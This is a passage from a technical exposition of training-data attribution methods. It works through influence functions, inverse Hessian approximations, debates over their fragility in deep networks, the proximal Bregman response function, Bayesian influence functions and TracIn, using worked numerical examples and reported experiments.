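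A more thorough remedy is to recompute the Hessian without the removed examples and take one Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss around the current parameters. This is exact for least squares, where the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that when one example is removed from a large enough dataset, the influence function's typical error is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the Newton step's, where $d$ is the number of parameters. But each group of removed examples needs its own inverse Hessian. Dividing by $1 - h_i$ avoids this for logistic regression and similar models, in which each example adds a rank-one term to the Hessian.

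### Avoiding the inverse

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take 4 terabytes to store. Building the Hessian takes on the order of $Np^2$ operations for $p$ parameters, and inverting it takes another $p^3$.

Fortunately, the formula never needs $H^{-1}$ by itself, only its product with one vector. Define

$$s_q = H^{-1} g_q$$

and the estimate for training example $i$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{N}\,s_q \cdot g_i$. An engineer can find $s_q$ by solving the equation $H s_q = g_q$, and there are ways to do so that only require multiplying $H$ by one vector at a time.

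The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\nabla R(\theta + r v) - \nabla R(\theta)}{r}$$

We could approximate the product of the Hessian $H$ and a vector by computing the gradient at two nearby points. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, gave a procedure that computes this product exactly without storing $H$, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

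Conjugate gradients, a standard method for large systems of equations, turns the problem into a search for the lowest point of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^\top H s - g_q^\top s$$

The gradient of this function is $Hs - g_q$, so it is zero where $s$ solves the equation. Each step uses one product $Hs$. An exact solution takes up to $p$ steps, though far fewer often give a good approximation. But each step has to go through the entire training set.

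The recursive stochastic estimate, often called LiSSA, uses only one example or a small batch per step. It starts from $s_0 = g_q$ and repeats

$$s_j = g_q + s_{j-1} - H_j\,s_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the randomly drawn batch. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and $g_q = 1$, and ignoring the randomness, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. A curvature of 3 gives 1, −1, 3, −5, which never settles, so the loss has to be scaled down first. Very flat directions are slow. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the recursion has only reached about 64 after 100 steps.

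*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, notes that accurate results often take thousands of steps. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that even when the loss is scaled, the recursion may fail to converge if the batches are too small. Earlier users had overlooked the need for large enough batches.

Once the engineer has $s_q$, she can reuse it for the entire training set, computing one gradient and one dot product per example. If she repeats a $t$-step recursion $r$ times, each query takes on the order of $Np + rtp$ operations. Koh and Liang's logistic regression had 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and they used ten repetitions of 5,000 steps. Ignoring constant factors, that comes to about 800 million operations, compared with nearly 4 trillion for building and inverting the Hessian. However,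 she could reuse the explicit inverse for all later queries, whereas each new query needs a new $s_q$.

Large networks still require a lot of computation or storage, because each query uses the gradient of every training example, and these gradients must be either recomputed or stored. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied the method to BERT, an early language model, after training only its upper layers on 10,000 examples. One query took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. At the same rate, a query over a million training examples would take about 17 hours. Later methods further reduced the computation needed to invert the Hessian by approximating it with products of much smaller matrices.

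### The 2017 tests

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining a logistic regression model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss in either direction, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, both with conjugate gradients and with the recursive estimate. Even a single repetition of the recursion was enough to identify the most influential images, though the estimates were noisier.

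They then tried a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. It had only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the digits because retraining took a lot of computation. After 500,000 steps it hadn't converged, and the loss had negative curvature in some directions, so they added damping of 0.01 to make the Hessian usable. For the 100 training images with the largest estimates, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

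This was an encouraging result in 2017, but the test favoured the method. Koh and Liang continued training from the network's trained weights for 30,000 steps with one image missing, instead of retraining from a new random start. This keeps the new network close to the old one and removes much of the random variation between training runs. They also tested only the images with the largest estimates, for one query, on a network far smaller than those in practical use even then.

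Influence functions also require a loss with useful second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested this on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. The curvature is zero on both pieces, so the formula doesn't account for how close an example is to the corner. As a result, it greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they computed the estimates from a slightly rounded version of the loss, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects measured by retraining on the original loss.

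In a demonstration close to the hospital engineer's problem, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 patients and 127 features to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who weren't, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they traced one of the wrong predictions, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children had harmed the prediction, and the fourth had helped.

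They also reversed 10% of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 emails and used the method to find the wrong ones. They had no query to trace, so they ranked each email by its estimated influence on its own loss. Checking emails in this order found the wrong labels sooner than checking those with the highest training loss first, and much sooner than checking at random.

Han and colleagues later tested larger removals on BERT. For each query, they deleted the 10% of training examples that most supported the prediction and retrained the model, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the model's confidence in its prediction fell by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 after random deletions. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 11.6 points, whereas random deletions raised it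 by 0.1. Deleting the examples that most opposed the prediction had weaker effects, raising confidence by 0.2 points on the first task and 2.0 on the second. The scores can therefore identify a group of a thousand supportive examples, but these results don't show that the scores rank the examples within that group correctly.

### Harmful examples with the query's label

Koh and Liang also asked whether a search for nearest neighbours among the inputs would have found the same examples. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish 1s from 7s, for which the influence formula simplifies. With $e$ for the size of the error (one minus the probability given to the correct label), and labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it becomes

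$$\frac{1}{N}\; y_q\,y_i\; e_q\,e_i\; x_q^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

Like the last-layer factorisation, this multiplies error by similarity, but the similarity term has the inverse Hessian between the two inputs. For images scaled to the same length, ranking by nearest neighbours gives the same order as ranking by the plain product $x_q \cdot x_i$.

Koh and Liang left out one part of the formula at a time to see what each contributes. Without the training error $e_i$, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already fitted well. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 appeared helpful to a query that was a 7, and every 1 appeared harmful. As with representer points, the labels alone determined the sign of the influence, because pixel values are never negative. But many of the harmful training images were actually 7s.

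A correctly labelled 7 can make another 7 harder to recognise if the two differ in a way that's rare in the rest of the data. Imagine images with just two pixels, which are nearly always equally bright. The Hessian might then be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a curvature of 1.9 when both weights change together and only 0.1 when one rises as the other falls. Let the training image be $(2, 1)$ and the query $(1, 2)$, both labelled 7. Their plain product is $2 + 2 = 4$, which suggests that the training image helps. With the inverse Hessian, the product is $-2.6$. The cheapest way to fit the training image is to raise the weight on the first pixel and lower the weight on the second, because other images, with equal pixels, hardly change their scores. The query depends mostly on the second pixel, so its score for 7 falls.

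Training images of the opposite class can also help a model classify an image. In another experiment, Koh and Liang retrained the last layer of Inception, a large image network, to distinguish dogs from fish. Some of the most helpful training images for recognising a particular image of a fish were photographs of dogs. A nearest-neighbour search that returns only images from the predicted class would miss these photographs.

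### Why outliers dominate, and relative influence

The examples with the highest influence scores are often mislabelled or bizarre. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, attribute this to the size of the examples' gradients. The model fits these examples badly, which makes their gradients large, so removing one would change the parameters a lot. A large change usually has some effect on the prediction for any query, even if most of the change is irrelevant to that query.

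As with representer points, the same few examples therefore keep appearing. For a logistic regression, Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test digits. Only 2,704 different images appeared, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 17%.

Their alternative, relative influence, asks which example would affect the query most for a fixed amount of change to the model. Suppose the weight of each example may change until the parameters have moved a distance $\delta$. A change of $\varepsilon$ moves them by $|\varepsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, so the largest allowed $\varepsilon$ is $\delta / \lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$. Multiplying by the influence and dropping the constants gives the score

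$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}$$

For a given query, the relative score ranks examples by the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change from removing each example. If the query's gradient is $(1, 0)$, an outlier with $H^{-1}g_i = (4, 8)$ has an ordinary score of 4, and a typical example with $H^{-1}g_i = (1, 0.2)$ has an ordinary score of 1. Their relative scores are 0.45 and 0.98, so the typical example ranks higher by relative score.

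A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of how far the parameters move. It divides the influence by $\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}$, the square root of the example's influence on itself. Koh and Liang had used high self-influence to find wrong labels, so this division lowers the rank of the examples they would have flagged.

With either version, more than 8,500 different digits appeared among the 10,000 top results, and the average probability of their labels rose to at least 93%. Barshan and colleagues then chose 100 test digits and retrained without the top training example for each, keeping the random seed fixed.

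| How the removed example was chosen | Rise in the query's loss (± standard error) | Distance moved by the parameters | Total change in training losses (root of summed squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative to parameter change | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative to loss change | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

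Removing the examples chosen by relative influence had about 80% of the effect on the query that removing the influence function's choices had, and a tenth of the effect on the rest of the model. Removing nearest neighbours had a little under half the effect of removing the influence function's choices. The standard errors are large, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the difference in their side effects.

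Relative influence also selects more of the examples that a nearest-neighbour search would find. For the digits, 26% to 35% of its top examples were also among the query's nearest neighbours, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% for ordinary influence. In a network that classifies surnames by language, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan, for the query "Vasyukov". Relative influence returned names with the same ending, such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

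Most people would find the second list more convincing, although Barshan and colleagues didn't test this on users. But it may not show which examples affected the prediction most, since the misclassified names may well have had larger effects. The ordinary scores are better for finding the clerk's mistakes, because relative influence ranks badly fitted examples lower.

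## Why influence functions and retraining disagree in deep networks

Influence functions agreed well with retraining on Koh and Liang's very small neural network. They agreed much less well in tests on bigger networks, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to flaws in the estimates and how much to flaws in the tests.

### Evidence that the estimates are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They deleted one flower at a time, continued training from the finished weights, and compared the change in a query's loss with the influence estimate. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (an L2 penalty on the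 weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which they thought might make the linear approximation less accurate.

They then tested larger image networks. For each network, they used the test image with the highest loss as the query and retrained without each of the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations, and the networks generally get deeper from top to bottom.

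| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five did better without it. Each figure comes from one query and 40 training images. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 40 items have a standard deviation of 0.16, so small differences in the table mean little.

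The correlation also depended on the query. For queries with a typical loss, most of the correlations were lower, at 0.29 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.09 for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 (both with weight decay). In a small network like Koh and Liang's, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. It also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues tested training images with scores at the 30th percentile instead of those with the highest scores, which Koh and Liang had tested.

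On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both queries. But the retraining was itself unreliable. Training the network for two more passes through the data, without removing anything, changed the loss on one query by 0.679. The effect of removing a single image would be hard to detect against a change of that size.

### Doubts about the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They suggest that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions. Curvature still rose with network size without a significant decline in accuracy, so it can't easily explain the earlier trend. However, they computed influence and retrained for the last layer only. An ordinary network's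 loss is convex in those weights, so adding earlier layers was less likely to cause errors.

They also object to using rank correlation to measure agreement. Two of their plots have a correlation of about 0.85, although the estimates match the measured changes apart from their scale in one and clearly don't in the other. They object to retraining from the finished weights as well. On MNIST, the query's loss fluctuated during this retraining, which they take as a sign that the network had left the minimum at which they computed the estimates. Basu and colleagues had checked this shortcut and found that it gave similar correlations to retraining from scratch.

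None of this shows that influence functions work for larger networks. Epifano and colleagues also found that the correlation fell sharply on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the number of parameters rose. They conclude that the tests are too flawed to establish whether the estimates are accurate.

### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the disagreement into five parts. They started with retraining from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they reached the quantity that influence functions compute.

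The starting point can determine where training ends. Take a model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and two training patients, with inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a target of 1 for both. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ brings the weights to $(1, 1)$. If we delete the second patient and retrain from $(0, 0)$, $w_2$ stays at 0, because the first patient's gradient for $w_2$ is always zero. If we instead continue from $(1, 1)$, $w_2$ stays at 1, because the model already fits the first patient perfectly. For a query with inputs $(0, 1)$, the retrained model outputs 0 and the continued model outputs 1. The influence function also gives an effect of zero for continued training, because the second patient's gradient is zero at $(1, 1)$. Bae and colleagues call the difference between the two training results the warm-start gap. It disappears when the loss has a single minimum.

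Damping also makes influence estimates differ from retraining. A deep network's Hessian rarely has positive curvature in every direction, so many programs use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, its curvature is never negative, but it can be zero, in which case the matrix has no inverse. The programs therefore add a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, damping of $\lambda = 0.1$ changes the estimate from $(0.1, 10)$ to $(0.099, 5)$, which halves the movement in the flat direction and barely changes it in the other.

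The damped formula is the influence function for a loss with an extra term, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2$, which penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values, $\theta_s$. Retraining doesn't include this term, and Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference the proximity gap.

Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. For example, training on the three regression points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 5)$ might stop at a slope of 1.200, short of the best slope of 1.429. If we then delete $(1, 1)$ and train to the end, the slope rises to 1.462, a change of 0.262. But finishing the training with all three points would have raised it by 0.229, so the deletion accounts for only 0.033. The effect of the extra training is called the non-convergence gap, and it probably explains much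 of the trouble on ImageNet. Bae and colleagues regard this effect as a nuisance, and say that influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining where it causes the disagreement.

The last two parts are approximation errors. Linearisation error arises because influence functions extrapolate along a straight line. Solver error arises because programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian. Stopping the recursive estimate early acts like extra damping. In the earlier example, 100 steps gave about 64 instead of 100, which is also what an exact solution with damping of about 0.006 would give.

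### Which differences are largest

Bae and colleagues studied tasks including regression, image classification and language modeling with a small model. For each task, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. After each deletion, they trained one network from scratch and another starting from the already trained weights. They then added damping, removed the effect of extra training, and continued step by step to the influence estimate. They measured each step's contribution to the disagreement as the average distance between the two successive networks' outputs on the training data.

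For logistic regression, all five parts of the disagreement were small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest, and linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller in most cases. In the language model, which was trained for only ten passes through the data to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap contributed most.

In further experiments on an MNIST network, weight decay reduced the overall disagreement, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger damping reduced linearisation and solver error but increased the proximity gap, so no single value of $\lambda$ minimises every part of the disagreement. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Wider networks had less linearisation error, and depth had no strong relationship with any part, which conflicts with the trends Basu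 and colleagues reported.

The distances aren't necessarily shares of the total, because differences in opposite directions may cancel. The warm-start gap probably also includes some random variation between training runs, which the decomposition doesn't separate.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that remains after allowing for the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For removing example $i$, it gives the parameters

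$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n\big(f(x_n;\theta),\, f(x_n;\theta_s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\,\ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2$$

The middle term has a minus sign, so minimising the expression raises the loss on example $i$. The other two terms keep the network's parameters and its predictions on the training data close to where they were.

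$D_n$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output $y$ has moved from the finished network's output $y_s$:

$$D_n(y, y_s) = \ell_n(y) - \ell_n(y_s) - \nabla\ell_n(y_s)\cdot(y - y_s)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$ as a function of the output. When the loss is half the squared error, the label cancels, leaving $\tfrac12(y - y_s)^2$. For classification, the term amounts to training on the finished network's own probabilities instead of the labels. If we leave out the middle term, the finished parameters are therefore already optimal, even when training stopped early, and extra training doesn't change them.

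In the regression that stopped at a slope of 1.200, deleting $(1, 1)$ by this definition, without damping, raises the slope by 0.015. The influence function's estimate of 0.014 is nearly exact. But in the fully trained model, deleting the point raises the slope by 0.033, more than twice as much, because the point's error is larger there.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on MNIST with the change in test loss measured in three ways. The table gives the rank correlations.

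| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* concludes that influence functions aren't necessarily fragile, but accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, from the one people usually assume. The figures mostly support this, though the agreement for LeNet is moderate. But the paper defines the PBRF by adding the conditions of influence functions to retraining, so the close match mainly confirms that linearisation and solver errors are small. It doesn't show that the PBRF is what users need.

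Bae and colleagues reply that many uses don't depend on exact retraining. This seems right for the hospital engineer looking for wrong labels. She wants a list of scans that make the current network worse, and she can check each label by hand. But a patient might ask whether the network would have recognised her pneumonia if the clerk had never uploaded the mislabelled scan. The answer depends on what retraining from scratch would produce, and the two-weight model shows that the PBRF can get this completely wrong.

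### Predicting a distribution of networks

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the original aim of predicting the results of retraining, but tried to predict their whole distribution across training runs. They tested this on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. For each deleted example, they compared the retrained networks' output on a query with a prediction from unrolling, which differentiates through the training steps. The correlation was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of runs per deletion, even though the original and retrained networks used independent random seeds.

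So an estimate can barely correlate with the effect measured in a single retraining and still predict the average effect well. This probably explains some of the poor results in earlier tests, although the experiment used a small network and tested unrolling rather than influence functions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of example $i$ in training set $D$ as a difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it:

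$$\Delta\big(\text{outputs after training on } D,\; \text{outputs after training on } D \setminus \{i\}\big)$$

The user can set $\Delta$ to the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This choice strongly affects which groups of training examples rank as most influential. In experiments that retrained models without random groups of examples, the top tenth of groups by change in the mean shared 47% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance for the concrete data, and 54% for MNIST. It shared only 8% and 11% with the top tenth by change in variance, about what chance would give.

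The distribution of trained networks after removing example $i$ can be estimated with influence functions by training many networks on the full data and shifting each one's parameters by its own estimate of the change, $\tfrac1N H^{-1}g_i$. On MNIST, this correctly identified training images whose removal would make an output vary less between training runs. But in a broader comparison, only unrolling captured changes in variance well.

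The shift has a justification that doesn't require a convex loss. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change as we take weight away from example $i$. If we average over the random choice of batches, each gradient step gives

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta\,(H_t\, r_t - g_i)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. As the parameters settle into a minimum, $r$ stops changing once $Hr = g_i$, so that $r = H^{-1}g_i$, which is the influence function. With $\eta = 1$ the update has the same form as the recursive estimate of the inverse Hessian, so a long training run in effect solves the same equation.

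The proof allows many minima, including flat valleys of them, but it requires a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace and training that converges quickly enough near a minimum. In directions with no curvature, the rate $r$ depends on the history of the run, and influence functions leave that part out. This omission made little difference for the concrete network, where the correlation between the predictions of unrolling and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The proof offers less assurance for a network whose training stops early. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that influence functions may perform poorly on such networks, while unrolling doesn't rely on convergence.

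The result also concerns sensitivity to how much an example counts in the loss, and removing the example can have a very different effect. In the model with two weights, halving the second patient's weight in the loss only slows training, and $w_2$ still eventually reaches 1. Unrolling over a long run therefore gives the second patient zero influence, as the influence function does, even though removing the patient leaves $w_2$ at 0.

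Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second justification. They assume that the parameters of trained networks follow a Boltzmann distribution, so the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. If nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, the influence function gives the best small shift for turning the distribution of networks trained with the example into the distribution of networks trained without it.

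### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a similar distribution to avoid the Hessian. They restrict it to parameters near the finished ones:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2\Big)$$

They then ask how the query's expected loss would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight $\beta_i$ in the sum. A standard result from statistical physics gives the answer as a covariance:

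$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_q]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\,\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_q)$$

Giving an example more weight makes networks with a low loss on that example more probable. If those networks also tend to have a low loss on the query, the expected loss on the query falls, so the example is helpful.

Suppose the curvature is constant around $\theta_s$ and the individual losses change linearly. The distribution is then Gaussian, with covariance matrix $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. A small move $\delta$ changes the two losses by $g_i \cdot \delta$ and $g_q \cdot \delta$, so

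$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_q) = g_q^\top (H + \gamma I)^{-1} g_i$$

This is the damped influence function, with damping $\gamma$. When the loss has a more complicated shape, the sampled covariance also reflects effects that the Hessian misses.

In practice, the program starts from the finished network and takes ordinary gradient steps, adding a pull back towards $\theta_s$ and some random noise to each step. At regular intervals it records the loss on every training example and every query, and at the end it computes the covariances of these losses. The method works with any differentiable network and needs only the finished parameters and the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has since adopted it.

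Kreer and colleagues tested the sampling method by retraining a network with about two million parameters on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The method's linear datamodeling score was about the same as that of EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. It was slightly better with smaller datasets and slightly worse with larger ones, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Sampling took about five times as long as EK-FAC. On much larger language models, it was up to a hundred times faster than EK-FAC when scoring 400 passages against 18 queries, but they didn't check those scores by retraining. On a very small language model where they did retrain, the method was less accurate than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

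More samples reduce random error, but they don't help if the sampler fails to explore the distribution properly. Nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose $\gamma$, and changing it changes the quantity being estimated. The method also samples networks close to the trained one, so it doesn't directly describe the networks that independent training runs would produce.

### Training the finished model further

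Outsiders often can't repeat an open-weight model's training because they don't know exactly how its developers trained it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that outsiders should measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, since they can't determine what the example contributed during training. Wei and colleagues regard the PBRF as tailored to influence functions and propose ordinary further training as the standard instead.

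Their procedure trains the finished model further on all the data, and separately on all the data except example $i$. The score is the average difference between the two resulting outputs:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[f\big(q;\,\theta_s + \Delta\theta(D \setminus \{i\}, \xi)\big) - f\big(q;\,\theta_s + \Delta\theta(D, \xi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters from further training, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. Subtracting the run on the full data removes the effect of extra training. In the regression that stopped at a slope of 1.200, training to the end would give the correct 0.033 for the slope.

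Wei and colleagues compared this standard with several gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. They left out each of 50 or 100 training examples in turn and averaged over 100 random orders, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. After a little further training, the plain product of the two gradients, $g_q \cdot g_i$, was among the closest matches, but its accuracy declined as training went on. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or the recursive estimate held up better over longer training but never matched the plain product's best results.

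The recursion for $r_t$ suggests why. Because $r_t$ starts at zero, after one step it equals $\eta g_i$, which does not depend on the Hessian. It approaches $H^{-1}g_i$ only after many steps.

Every method matched the standard, the scores from further training, much less well on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews than on the tabular datasets. The standard itself may be partly responsible, because its scores behaved differently on these two datasets. Which method looks best also depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave open how long it should be.

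## Following an example's effect through the training run

Influence functions and further training both start from the finished network, but an example that shaped the network early in training may have almost no gradient by then. The second patient in the model with two weights was one such example. If the network eventually memorises the wrong label on the clerk's scan, that scan's final gradient is also tiny, however much the scan affected other predictions during training. An engineer who kept a record of the training run can use it to look for these earlier effects.

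### Adding up the steps with TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, credits each training example with the change in the query's loss during the steps that used it. Suppose step $t$ uses only example $i$. It moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\, g_i(\theta_t)$, and if the step is small, the query's loss falls by about

$$\ell_q(\theta_t) - \ell_q(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\; g_q(\theta_t)\cdot g_i(\theta_t)$$

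A positive dot product means that the step on the training example also improved the prediction for the query. TracIn adds this up over every step that used the example:

$$\text{TracIn}(i, q) = \sum_{t\,:\,i \text{ used}} \eta_t\; g_q(\theta_t)\cdot g_i(\theta_t)$$

If we used the exact changes in loss, the scores of all the training examples would add up to the total drop in the query's loss over the run. With a batch of $b$ examples, though, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change among them. The approximate change is easy to divide. The batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example gets its own dot product divided by $b$.

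In the model with two weights, TracIn gives the right answer where the influence function gives zero. For the query with inputs $(0, 1)$ and a target of 1, the loss (half the squared error) falls from 0.5 to 0, entirely because of steps on the second patient. With small steps, that patient's score is therefore 0.5. This matches the effect of retraining from $(0, 0)$ without the patient, which would leave the loss at 0.5 instead of 0.

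Computing the sum over every step means replaying the run for each new query, unless the developers logged the gradients during training. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ instead:

$$\text{TracInCP}(i, q) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c\; g_q(\theta_c)\cdot g_i(\theta_c)$$

This treats the example as if training had used it once at each checkpoint. Here is the calculation for the clerk's scan and the new patient, in a network with two parameters:

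| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Scan's gradient | Query's gradient | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | −3 | −0.3 |
| Middle | 0.1 | (1, −0.5) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1 | −0.1 |
| Late | 0.01 | (0.02, 0.01) | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.008 | −0.00008 |

The total is about −0.4, so by this estimate the scan raised the patient's loss by about 0.4. The last checkpoint contributes almost nothing because the network has memorised the scan's label by then.

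Pruthi and colleagues checked both approximations on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss at each step correlated at 0.978. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did. They recommend saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, not at the unstable start of training or at the end, when gradients are tiny.

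They also relabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the same portion of the influence-function and representer-point rankings contained less than half. All three methods used only the last layer. An early checkpoint ranked more of the mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more of the mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

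### What TracIn leaves out

TracIn measures a step's immediate effect on the query's loss, but later steps can undo that effect. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and a step shifts the parameters slightly along two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Each later step multiplies the first shift by $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ and the second by $1 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.995$. After 100 steps, practically nothing remains of the first shift and 61% of the second remains, but TracIn counts both in full.

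The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language-model developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. An example with gradient $(1, 0.01)$ may then move both parameters about equally, so the dot product no longer measures the effect of the step. Adam also uses momentum, which carries part of each step over from earlier batches. Pruthi and colleagues say the derivation should change to suit the optimiser, though they expect the checkpoint formula to stay the same. The ideal version assumes one example per batch and no momentum, which Hammoudeh and Lowd consider unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

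The checkpoint formula can also score an example that wasn't in the training set, such as a scan that arrived last week. Pruthi and colleagues interpret this score as the influence the scan would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. Activation comparison can rank such a scan too, but the TracIn score estimates what training on it would have done.

### Differentiating through every step

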